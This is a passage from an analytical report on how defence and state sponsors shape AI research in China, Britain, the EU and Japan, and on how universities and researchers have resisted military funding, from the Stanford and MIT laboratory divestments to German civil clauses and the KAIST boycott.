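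Professors still propose most of the science foundation's projects, and peer reviewers choose among them. The foundation has influenced proposals in milder ways, by making AI a separate application category in 2018 and by now asking applicants whether their basic research is free exploration or directed at a goal. A professor could describe the same study of noisy speech either way, so the answers are a poor guide to what Chinese researchers do.

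In 2021, the year DARPA's explainable AI programme ended, the Chinese foundation started a large research plan on explainable and general AI methods. This bears on the earlier question of whether DARPA created the field, because a civilian sponsor in a rival country wanted much the same research. The foundation may have been copying DARPA, but it also had the same reason to be interested, since deep learning systems are hard to interpret in both countries.

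### Seven universities and the defence industry

Seven Chinese universities have much closer ties to defence than the rest: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. They answer to the industry ministry, which also oversees the defence industry, rather than to the education ministry.

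Alex Joske studied these universities in 2019 for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives money from Australia's defence department. He estimated that about half of their research spending went on defence. He reported that more than 10,000 of their graduates joined the defence research sector every year, just under 30 per cent of those who found jobs. The defence share of research funding is roughly similar at Georgia Tech, which gets 60 per cent of its research money from the DoD. The comparison is rough because Joske pieced his figures together from scattered public documents.

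Military–civil fusion, the policy of joining civilian and military development, is meant to bring other universities into defence work. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. In 2018 You Zheng, a vice-president of Tsinghua University, which belongs to the education ministry, wrote publicly that the university would follow the policy in AI. You also described a military AI laboratory that Tsinghua was building with backing from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

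Chinese leaders adopted the military-civil fusion policy because they thought civilian and military researchers were sharing too little. The evidence does not show that the policy gives the armed forces whatever any civilian laboratory invents, as foreign analysts sometimes imply, and a national strategy does not by itself determine what a professor works on next.

#### What contract notices can show

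Procurement records are better evidence because they name a buyer and a seller. In 2025 Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, 338 of which won at least two. The winners included universities, but about three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. The armed forces seem to rely on civilian companies for AI more than the attention paid to the seven universities would suggest.

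A public contract notice shows that a university agreed to do a particular job for the armed forces. It gives little information about the university's other laboratories, and readers can't tell from it whether the researchers would have studied the problem anyway. Public notices also understate the total because they leave out secret contracts.

Analysts have to infer the rest. A computer scientist at Beihang who publishes on image recognition may have military funding or only a science foundation grant. A co-author at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, makes a military interest more likely but doesn't show who chose the topic. Clark Thompson made a similar leap in the 1980s, when he inferred from the DoD's share of funding that the military directed American computer science. Secrecy makes the leap more tempting in China, where few interviews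 or proposals are available to check it. These inferences matter because American officials rely partly on such lists and affiliations when they screen researchers' Chinese ties.

#### Surveillance research

The Chinese state is probably the world's largest buyer of surveillance technology, which could lead the country's universities to specialise in the subject. In 2022, Ashwin Acharya, Max Langenkamp and James Dunham of CSET tested whether they do, using a program to find papers on tasks such as recognising faces and counting crowds. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote more than a third of the world's papers on visual surveillance between 2015 and 2019, but they also wrote more than a third of all computer vision papers, so much of their lead in surveillance reflects how many vision researchers China has.

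The line between surveillance and ordinary vision research is also unclear in other countries. Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, in *Nature* in 2025, collected about 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference and 23,000 patents that drew on them. They read 100 of the papers closely and found that 90 per cent involved extracting data about people. American and Chinese institutions were both prominent in this work. A Chinese professor who studies face recognition could have picked up the subject from the international literature without prompting from the police.

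The best evidence that the Chinese state changed AI research concerns companies. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared facial-recognition firms whose police contracts gave them access to a lot of camera footage with firms whose contracts gave them less. The firms with more footage went on to write more software, including products for commercial customers. The footage, and not just the money, seems to have helped them, much as DARPA's recordings and test sets helped American speech research. A university laboratory with access to police data might respond the same way, but the economists did not study universities.

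### Britain's Alan Turing Institute

British universities get most of their public money for AI projects from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body, and some from the defence ministry. UKRI's priorities leave considerable freedom. It promises almost half of its budget to "discovery and curiosity-driven research" in its strategy for 2026 to 2031 (UKRI, 2026). The Alan Turing Institute, a charity that works with universities as the national institute for AI and data science, has had much less freedom.

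The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 to work on subjects including health, the environment and defence, and in 2024 the government announced a further £100 million for it, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to its chairman, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI that Britain controls itself, first. Kyle added that its "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

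The government argued that the institute had spread itself too thinly. Kyle wanted it to do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do, and to give taxpayers value for money. Patrick Vallance, a science minister, told the House of Lords that September that it had to move from "a broad portfolio of projects toward a more focused model", according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). This is a reasonable argument for having fewer projects but a weaker one for choosing defence, since an institute could also concentrate on health, where neither companies nor single universities can easily assemble the data.

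#### What staff objected to

Well before the letter, at the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a statement that they lacked confidence in the institute's leadership, and a UKRI review that year had found that its governance needed to change, according to BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025). The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further and called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up" (UKTN, *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank*, 2025).

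In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* reports that they accused the leaders of misusing public money, creating a toxic working environment and failing to carry out the charity's mission. BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reports that they also warned the institute could collapse, because Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not put defence first. The complaint was mostly about how the institute was run and its dependence on one sponsor. Some staff may also have objected to military research on principle, but the complaint doesn't show how many. The chief executive, Jean Innes, stepped down in September.

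#### Seventy-eight projects

By autumn the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 research projects that did not fit its new direction. The *Guardian* had reported over the summer that the institute was shutting down work on online safety, the housing crisis and health inequality. It replaced these projects with a mission to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyberattacks, and with closer work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

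The sponsor made a specific demand and threatened the institute's budget, and within months the institute dropped work outside the sponsor's priorities. This sequence suggests steering, but 78 is too high an estimate of the letter's effect. Some projects had already finished, and others may have continued at universities after the institute spun them out. The institute had also begun its overhaul before Kyle wrote, as The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty* points out. Innes was already talking in March about a big shift towards fewer projects. Without the letter, the institute would probably still have closed many of the projects, but it would have had less reason to favour defence in choosing which to keep.

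The institute did not drop all its other work at once. Its October 2025 programme still included work on health and environmental forecasting, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). The institute's leaders presented the change as a welcome challenge. In its annual report, the Alan Turing Institute (2025) wrote that it was "proud to play our part at this critical time". A charity whose main funder had just threatened it could be expected to say something like this.

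#### Where the institute stands now

UKRI increased the pressure on the Alan Turing Institute in 2026. A panel it appointed found clear evidence of excellent science but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also wanted the institute to bring back outside scientific advice, which might give researchers some protection from ministers' changing priorities. The institute had until September to produce a plan for independent assessment.

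Its new chief executive, George Williamson, came from a government unit that builds devices for the intelligence agencies. He told the *Guardian* in October that the institute would focus mainly on "national resilience", including guarding critical systems and spotting disinformation spread by foreign states (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He also said that the institute could build smaller, nationally owned AI models for start-ups, and warned that "political and commercial pressures" could limit Britain's access to foreign systems. The US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June.

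NSF cancelled grants on disinformation in 2025 because officials thought such research could threaten free speech, while in Britain the subject is part of a security programme. A researcher who wanted to detect false claims could now do so at the Turing if the claims came from a hostile state, but work on domestic rumours about vaccines would be harder to fit into the programme.

The change also affects whom the institute hires. The Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised a fixed-term post in its defence directorate, with a salary between £45,505 and £51,241 and a September closing date, to help protect essential services, including their older computer systems, from cyberattacks. Early-career researchers often have to take whichever posts exist, so a few years of such hiring could change what a generation of British AI researchers learns, even if established professors don't change subject.

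By the end of November the institute's position looked safer. Reviewers had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). British AI researchers as a whole have not moved into defence work as the institute has. In October UKRI (2026) announced 20 Turing AI Fellows, who share the Turing name with the institute but hold their own grants, for work ranging from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety. So the government has greatly changed the institute's agenda but has so far had much less effect on that of British universities.

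### Europe's civilian-only rule

National governments pay for most public research in the European Union, but the EU's own programme, Horizon Europe, is large enough to matter to nearly every research university. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is €95.5 billion, according to EUbusiness' *Horizon Europe* (2026). Its founding regulation requires projects to focus exclusively on civil applications.

The rule applies to a project's purpose, not to every later use of its results. A laboratory may use Horizon money to study speech recognition in noise, even if soldiers could use the results, but it may not propose a battlefield radio. European applicants therefore have good reason to leave out the kind of paragraph about military uses that American applicants add to their DoD proposals, as described earlier.

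Civilian research can also be controversial. Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, funded iBorderCtrl, a project that tested an AI lie detector for travellers at the EU's borders. Manchester Metropolitan University took part. The project complied with the programme's civilian-only rule because border control counts as civil security.

The EU funds defence research separately through the European Defence Fund, which has about €8 billion for the same seven years, roughly a twelfth of Horizon Europe's budget. About a third of the fund is for research, and the rest is for developing equipment. Universities can join its projects, usually alongside defence companies. At EU level, defence is a minor sponsor of university computing compared with the DoD in the United States.

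#### The rule is already loosening

The EU began changing its current research programme before the next one started. In September 2025 the European Parliament's industry and research committee backed support under Horizon Europe for civil applications with potential military uses, as part of a wider rearmament plan (ERA Portal Austria's *ITRE backs proposed measures to boost EU support for security and defence* (2025)). In June 2026 the EU opened a €100 million call to help defence companies grow as it extended research and innovation funding to defence, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026).

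The European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that helps turn research into products, has gone furthest towards funding defence work. Its 2027 programme, which has a budget of about €1.8 billion, includes a call for defence technology, according to EconoTimes' *Commission Adopts EIC 2027 Work Programme With Estimated €1.816 Billion Budget* (2026). Most of this money is more relevant to start-ups than to university research groups, although doctoral students may found some of those start-ups.

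#### "Dual-use by design"

For 2028 to 2034 the European Commission has proposed a much larger programme, worth €175 billion before allowing for inflation. The European Commission (2026) would divide it into four parts. The last column shows what the member states want to allow:

| Part of the programme | € billion | Military connection under the member states' text |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent Science | 44.1 | Dual-use research allowed |
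| Competitiveness and Society | 75.9 | Dual-use research allowed |
| Innovation | 38.8 | Dual-use research allowed, and defence-focused projects up to a cap |
| European Research Area | 16.2 | Dual-use research allowed |

In June 2026, the member states, meeting in the Council of the EU, agreed most of their position on Horizon Europe, leaving out everything that depends on the size of the budget. They made a "dual-use by design approach" one of the principles that apply to the whole programme (Council of the EU, *Horizon Europe Package*, 2026).

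The effect depends largely on how officials apply the phrase. If it only allows applicants to mention military uses, researchers could carry on as before and describe their work more frankly. If reviewers give higher marks to projects with military potential, more of those projects will be funded, and some applicants will adapt.

When European research ministers discussed allowing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe in September 2025, most accepted them subject to safeguards. Lithuania wanted simpler procedures first. Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual use projects in Horizon Europe* reports that Austria's minister, Eva-Maria Holzleitner, called for caution and for more research on preventing conflict and keeping the peace. The DoD had abandoned similar social science research six months earlier when it ended Minerva.

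Universities mostly want tighter limits on dual-use and defence research. The European University Association, which has more than 900 members and affiliates, wants to confine dual-use research to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards. EUA (2026) argues that allowing it everywhere threatens the programme's civil character, especially in Excellent Science, and strongly opposes defence-only projects in the European Innovation Council.

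A separate list of dual-use calls would let researchers avoid military work without having to guess how reviewers will read a proposal, an advantage the universities do not stress. It would also make the effect of the funding much easier to study, because economists could compare the listed topics with the others.

The association does welcome some of the member states' other changes. The member states want shorter topic descriptions with less detail about methods, and a balance between set topics and researchers' own ideas. They would also loosen the link between the Commission's priorities and the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists' proposals in any field. An AI professor with an ERC grant would probably notice the new military principle less than a colleague who answers calls on set topics.

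#### The state of the negotiations

The European Parliament's industry and research committee planned to vote on the Horizon Europe 2028-2034 proposal in September 2026 but voted on 10 November, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. Members want a budget of €200 billion and a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on priorities and help draft calls, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). They also warned against weakening the independence of the ERC and the EIC. Some members had raised concerns about dual use a year earlier (Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal*).

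After that vote, the full Parliament still had to approve the position, and negotiations could begin only once the member states had agreed their own mandate, including on funding. A related dispute concerns the planned European Competitiveness Fund, which would pool 14 existing funds. The committee wants to raise it from €234 billion to €264 billion and add new support for defence research, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). Member states want more control over its defence awards, as they have in the existing defence fund (The Brussels Times' *EU advances plan to consolidate funding tools, pushing clean tech, defence* (2026)). Universities could therefore get defence funding from two large programmes from 2028, with different officials choosing the topics.

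### How much choice do researchers have?

It is too early to measure any effect of the new European rules, and the evidence from China and Britain is of very different kinds:

| | Main sponsors | Who sets the topics | Best evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | DoD, NSF and other agencies | Programme managers, peer reviewers and, since 2025, political appointees | Shared evaluations changed research methods |
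| China | Science foundation, ministries, local governments, armed forces | National plans, peer reviewers and military buyers | AI degrees multiplied after the 2017 plan |
| Britain | UKRI, with some defence money | Mostly researchers and UKRI; ministers at the Turing | The Turing dropped projects outside its new mission |
| European Union | National governments, Horizon Europe and a small defence fund | Researchers in the ERC; officials and member states elsewhere | None yet from the 2028 rules |

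American researchers who lost one sponsor could usually turn to another. When ARPA lost interest in an idea, NSF might still fund it, and vice versa. This protection depends more on how much sponsors' priorities differ than on how many sponsors there are. China has many sponsors, but they all follow the same national plans, so they may all reject a professor's out-of-favour subject for the same reason. AI is such a high priority for all of them that Chinese AI researchers probably feel this less than their colleagues in the humanities do.

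The United States has moved somewhat in the same direction with the August 2025 order on grants and with AI Forge, a joint NSF and DARPA programme.

Europe's advantage is that its governments have different priorities, so a laboratory that the European Union turns down can apply to a national agency instead. Some German universities refuse military research entirely. The Alan Turing Institute had no such alternative, because the British government supplied most of its money and could threaten to withdraw it. A letter from the government would have had much less influence on a British professor with a UKRI grant, a European grant and a company contract.

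## How have universities and researchers tried to limit military influence, and did it work?

Universities have tried to limit military influence by giving up laboratories, insisting on open publication or banning military research. Individual researchers have turned down grants or boycotted colleagues. These measures can change the research, but they can also just move it elsewhere or change how people describe it.

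### Giving up the laboratory

In 1969, students at Stanford and MIT demanded an end to war research. They mainly targeted two large laboratories that the universities owned but ran separately from ordinary teaching.

Stanford set up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do research for companies. It lost money until a new director pursued military contracts. By 1969, SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with $16.4 million at the university, according to Leslie (1993) in *The Cold War and American Science*. Some of SRI's work concerned chemical weapons and counterinsurgency in Thailand.

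A committee of staff and students considered two plans that would have changed SRI's research. The majority wanted to sell the institute on condition that it gave up chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" work. A minority wanted Stanford to take control of the institute and redirect its research. SRI's employees disliked both plans. In May 1969 the trustees voted to give up the institute without restrictions, because they thought restrictions would cripple it.

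SRI kept its military clients and its AI group, which continued to work for ARPA. Decades later, a DARPA project at SRI produced the technology behind Apple's assistant Siri.

Stanford was stricter on its own campus. After students occupied an electronics laboratory for nine days, the faculty senate passed rules that effectively banned classified research. About $2 million of existing contracts were no longer allowed under the rules. One laboratory closed, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI, a couple of miles away, taking $800,000 in contracts with them. The 1971 survey of Stanford's contracts showed that unclassified military research continued.

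MIT first tried to redirect its Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed guidance systems for spacecraft and submarine missiles. A panel recommended that MIT keep the laboratory but shift it towards domestic and social problems, and in October 1969 the university's president, Howard Johnson, announced that MIT would not renew the laboratory's contract for the Polaris and Poseidon missiles (The Harvard Crimson (1969)). The laboratory's founder, Charles Stark Draper, objected that defence research was vital and that there was too little civilian money to replace military funding, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969).

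Draper was right about the money. The Ford Foundation offered $1 million for the conversion, while the laboratory was spending about $50 million a year. Sternhell (1969) reported in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* that protesters had obtained a private memo about the grant and called the conversion plan a fraud. The laboratory's new director replied that time would prove them wrong. The following May, MIT gave up the laboratory instead of converting it (The Harvard Crimson, *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*).

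About ten years later, the independent Draper Laboratory was still working mainly on missile guidance, including for the Trident missile. A third of its directors had ties to MIT, and more than 300 MIT students had worked or studied there in a year, according to Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*. MIT also kept its other big defence laboratory, Lincoln, on the grounds that its research was "not so close to the hardware". MIT still runs Lincoln and has strong academic links with Draper, according to The Tech's *Some Notes on Recent Protests at MIT* (2024).

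Both separations therefore changed who owned the research much more than its subject. Stanford's ban on secrecy probably had a larger effect on education. Before the ban, almost all the faculty and a third of the students in the electronics laboratories held security clearances. Afterwards, doctoral students on campus had to work on something publishable. A ban on secrecy posed little threat to either university's AI laboratory, because ARPA mostly paid them for unclassified work.

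### Carnegie Mellon's rule on openness

Carnegie Mellon has long had a similar rule. Its academic departments generally may not do classified research or accept contracts that stop them from publishing. The university exempts semi-autonomous units, above all the Software Engineering Institute, which it runs for the DoD. A sponsor can therefore still fund classified work at Carnegie Mellon through these units.

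This rule limits secrecy but does not restrict the purpose of research. In February 2019 the US Army opened an AI task force at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center. The university's president, Farnam Jahanian, said it had a long history of unclassified defence research with civilian uses. Participation was voluntary, and the vice president for research, Michael McQuade, expected the first projects to be unclassified too. He said they would involve automating logistics and predicting when equipment needs maintenance.

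Critics at Carnegie Mellon objected mainly that nobody had consulted them, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Some students, faculty remain uneasy about CMU's Army AI Task Force* (2019). Robert Strauss, an economist who joined the university in 1979, said that classified defence research was not part of its culture when he arrived, and that "the line has blurred now". Reporters asked Farnam Jahanian, the university's president, whether it had set up an ethics committee to assess the partnership. He did not answer directly, but said the task force would provide a forum for discussing ethics.

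The task force went ahead, and the Army later made it a permanent centre in Pittsburgh. The university had not obviously broken its rule, since a program that predicts when a helicopter will need repairs can be entirely open. A general at the launch also mentioned using face recognition in combat, and academics routinely publish research on face recognition.

Openness rules exclude some contracts, help foreign students join projects that export controls might otherwise close to them, and let outsiders see what a sponsor is paying for. But a department could follow these rules fully and still take all its research questions from the Army.

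### Germany's civil clauses

A civil clause goes further by committing a university to research for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and roughly 70 German universities and colleges now have one. The clauses vary widely. The Technical University of Darmstadt asks researchers to check their own projects and refers doubtful cases to an ethics committee, while some universities have little more than a sentence about peace in their charters.

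The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology shows how easily research can avoid a civil clause. It was formed in 2009 from a national research centre that had a civil clause and a university that did not, so for years the rules for a project depended on which half of the institute it belonged to.

Clauses are also hard to apply to dual-use research. A clause can clearly exclude a contract for missile guidance software, but it is much less clear whether it excludes a civilian grant for a drone that navigates without satellite signals. Most AI research is closer to the second case, so a clause probably affects whom AI researchers work for more than what they work on. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing papers from similar German departments with and without a clause.

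#### Bavaria forbids the clauses

In July 2024 Bavaria passed a law to support the German armed forces. It said universities should cooperate with the military, and must do so if the state's science ministry, at the military's request, found this necessary for national security. It also let the military use research results and banned civil clauses.

The teachers' union GEW Bayern and about 200 other plaintiffs challenged Bavaria's law on university cooperation with the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. In March 2026 the state's constitutional court struck down compulsory cooperation because only the federal government may legislate on defence, but it upheld the general instruction to cooperate. The union called the ruling a major partial success (*Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen*, 2026).

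The ban on civil clauses survived largely for a procedural reason. According to the court's press release, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), only a university or faculty could challenge the ban over a loss of self-government, and none was among the plaintiffs. A university could still bring a case.

The court also read the ban narrowly. In its view, the law does not let the armed forces take a researcher's results without permission. It only stops a university from using a clause to prevent the owner of an invention from putting it to military use. On this reading, the ban gives individual researchers more freedom. The plaintiffs argued that academic freedom also includes a university's right to decide collectively which partners to accept.

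The ban probably led few Bavarian researchers to change projects, since no state university there seems to have had a clause to remove. According to the full judgment, *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the state government also conceded that universities may still declare civilian research a priority. A department that hires only medical AI researchers will do very little for the army, even if its charter allows military research.

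### Japan's taboo and how it weakened

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, made the broadest promise. Out of remorse for scientists' role in the Second World War, it vowed in 1950 never to take part in research for war, and repeated the vow in 1967.

In 2015 Japan's defence ministry started a fund for basic research that might help future defence equipment. The Science Council of Japan responded in March 2017 with its *Statement on Research for Military Security*. The statement reaffirmed the council's two earlier vows against military research and objected that ministry officials, rather than outside experts, oversaw projects once they had begun. It asked each university to review proposals that might serve military research and called for more civilian funding, but it did not forbid anyone to apply.

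The ministry says outside experts choose the projects, its staff do not interfere with the research, and researchers may publish freely. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an official can monitor a project's progress without changing its content.

#### Did the statement keep universities away?

The ministry's figures for applications up to 2025 are in *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025), and its budget for the early years is in an overview of the fund, *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*. Universities here include technical colleges and shared research institutes:

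| Year | University applications | Applications from companies and public institutes | Budget, ¥ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 51 | 0.3 |
| 2016 | 23 | 21 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 22 | 82 | 11.0 |
| 2018 | 12 | 61 | 10.1 |
| 2020 | 9 | 111 | 9.5 |
| 2022 | 11 | 91 | 10.1 |
| 2024 | 44 | 159 | 10.4 |
| 2025 | 123 | 217 | 11.4 |
| 2026 | 291 | 269 | about 12.9 |

University applications fell by 60 per cent in 2016, before the statement. Applications from companies and public institutes fell by almost as much that year, perhaps because the fund had accepted only nine of the first 109 proposals. The early fall in university applications is therefore weak evidence that the statement made little difference.

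In 2017 the budget rose about 18-fold. Applications from companies and public institutes nearly quadrupled, but university applications did not rise, and by 2020 they had fallen to nine. The statement was probably one reason universities held back when other applicants did not, along with the older taboo and the public argument about the fund. Several universities banned applications, and in 2018 Hokkaido University gave up a grant it already held for research on reducing drag on ships.

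These measures kept universities out of the fund for about seven years. They probably had much less effect on what Japanese academics studied, because researchers working on subjects such as ship hulls could seek money from the country's main civilian grant scheme, which is about twenty times as large.

#### Why universities came back

University applications rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026 while the budget grew by only about a quarter, so more generous funding can't explain most of the increase. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to financial pressure and shifting attitudes. Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University says the Science Council itself has taken a more balanced view of dual-use research since 2022 (Mulko, 2026, *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования*, relaying a South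 China Morning Post report). The ministry also added a type of grant in 2025 for projects that researchers run independently.

Shinshu University dropped its ban in November 2025 and won three grants the next year, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. An editorial in the regional newspaper Shinano Mainichi Shimbun, *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), accuses the university's leaders of ignoring staff and students who objected. It also blames the government for underfunding national universities since 2004 and for weakening the Science Council's independence after the 2017 statement.

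Universities won 30 of the fund's 47 awards in 2026, and 11 universities, including Nagoya, Osaka and Keio, won for the first time. Medicine and medical engineering had the most projects, with 11, followed by materials with seven and energy with six, according to a Kyodo report that the Russian outlet Sputnik relayed in *日本“军事研究”资助应征数激增* (2026). Many of these researchers may have a new sponsor for work they would have done anyway. The figures cover every field, so they are weak evidence about AI research.

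Japan's defence ministry plans to commission weapons research directly from universities from fiscal 2027, according to *武器開発研究 大学に委託/軍事研究所設置も狙う 防衛省の下請け機関化* (2026), an article in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The newspaper strongly opposes the plan, and the money is not yet in the budget. If the plan goes ahead, universities that returned to defence funding for their own basic research will have to decide whether to also work on problems the ministry sets.

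### A professor who turned the money down

Individual researchers can refuse military funding without their university's agreement. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher who taught at the University of Texas at Austin and then at the University of Michigan, has explained in an essay why he takes no military money. He was a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and became a Quaker. He believes that countries should settle conflicts without violence, and he does not want his work to support an institution that settles them with violence.

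Kuipers wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT on how people form mental maps of places. When he finished it in the late 1970s, the only sponsor he could find to continue this research wanted cruise missiles that could find their own way to a target. He moved into medical AI instead, where he developed methods for programs to reason about physical systems, such as the human body, with incomplete information. He later returned to maps with civilian funding and studied how robots can learn their way around.

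In this case, refusing military money changed the researcher's own work. Because no other sponsor was available at the time, military funding influenced his choice of subject even though he never accepted it. A count of DoD grants would miss this influence.

Kuipers presents his career as evidence that a computer scientist can succeed without defence funding. It shows that this is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how hard it is, because people who refused the funding and then failed to get a permanent job are less likely to write essays about it. The difficulty also depends on the field, since a professor of medical AI can apply to health agencies, while somebody who works on unmanned aircraft has far fewer alternatives.

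### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean science and technology university, opened a research centre on AI and defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would develop autonomous weapons. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries signed a letter announcing a boycott of the whole university. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with them until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organised the letter, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning.

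KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that promise almost immediately. He said the university had never intended to build such weapons and that the centre would work on areas such as logistics, unmanned navigation and flight training. Walsh called off the boycott within days.

The signatories got what they asked for, but it is uncertain whether they changed any research. The centre stayed open with the same partner. If Shin was right about its plans, the boycott only corrected a misleading description. The promise might have ruled out some later project, but the university did not agree to any outside inspection. It would also be hard to say which projects the promise covers, since software that tracks a moving object is useful in a weapon whether or not a person decides to fire.

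The boycott worked quickly because KAIST depends on its international reputation and because the demand was narrow. A demand to give up all defence research would have required the university to sacrifice much more, and would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

### What AI researchers object to

Surveys support that guess. In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. A majority strongly opposed people in their field working on lethal autonomous weapons. Far fewer objected to work on military surveillance, and very few to work on military logistics.

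Georgetown's CSET surveyed a different group, AI professionals in American industry. Gupta's (2020) summary of the study, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, reports that most were positive or neutral about working with the DoD. Combining neutral and positive answers may overstate their enthusiasm. Most said they would join a hypothetical humanitarian project but avoid a battlefield one. Many were willing to take DoD money for basic research. Some cited limits on publishing or a lack of control over the direction of the work as reasons to refuse.

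Only about 4 per cent of those invited replied, so people with strong views may be over-represented. Both surveys also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the widespread use of large language models, so opinions may have changed since.

People who had already worked with the DoD viewed it more favorably than those who hadn't. The experience may have reassured them, they may have got used to work that had once troubled them, or they may have liked the department from the start. Gupta raises the first two possibilities, but the survey can't distinguish among the three.

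If these attitudes still hold, a military sponsor can avoid most objections by paying for basic research, maintenance and logistics. This is roughly what the Army did at Carnegie Mellon. Such a sponsor still has plenty of influence over AI research, because little of the field's work consists of building weapons.

### The case for taking the money

The simplest argument for defence research is that a democracy is entitled to defend itself and needs good technology to do so. Bavaria's government told the constitutional court that Russia's attack on Ukraine had shown that Germany needs strong armed forces again, and that universities' knowledge and graduates are essential to them. A supporter of the law in the Bavarian parliament called civil clauses a relic of a false sense of security. This argument is a good answer to the claim that every defence grant corrupts science. It is still compatible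 with the view, held by the computer scientists who criticised Strategic Computing in the 1980s, that the military pays for too much of a field.

Supporters of military research also appeal to academic freedom. When Stanford debated classified research in 1966, Frederick Terman, who had built up its engineering school, argued that professors had a right to do it. He pointed out that Harvard had banned it publicly while letting its staff do it as consultants or through MIT. A ban restricts researchers who sincerely disagree with it, but it can also spare students and junior researchers, who are less free than professors to turn down a project, from having to ask to be excused.

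Much defence-funded AI research is open and useful to civilians, such as speech recognition for languages that companies ignore and DARPA's work on explaining AI decisions. Armies will use AI whether or not universities help them, so research that makes it more reliable could prevent deaths. Refusing to do this research might leave the armed forces with worse systems and the public with less information about them.

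Refusal may also just pass the work to somebody else. The experience of Stanford and MIT strongly supports this argument, since the same people continued much of the same research under new owners, and the universities lost what little control they had. The argument is less convincing where the necessary skills are rare. It also does not apply to somebody like Kuipers, who objects to doing the work himself and did not claim that his refusal would stop anyone from building a cruise missile.

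Finally, the effect of refusing defence money depends on who pays instead. Our professor could probably keep the same questions under an NSF grant and lose only the military deadlines. A laboratory may also turn to companies, but the study by Babina and colleagues suggests that this has its own drawbacks. For example, if a maker of voice assistants funded the work, the professor might spend the next three years studying the accents of that company's best customers.
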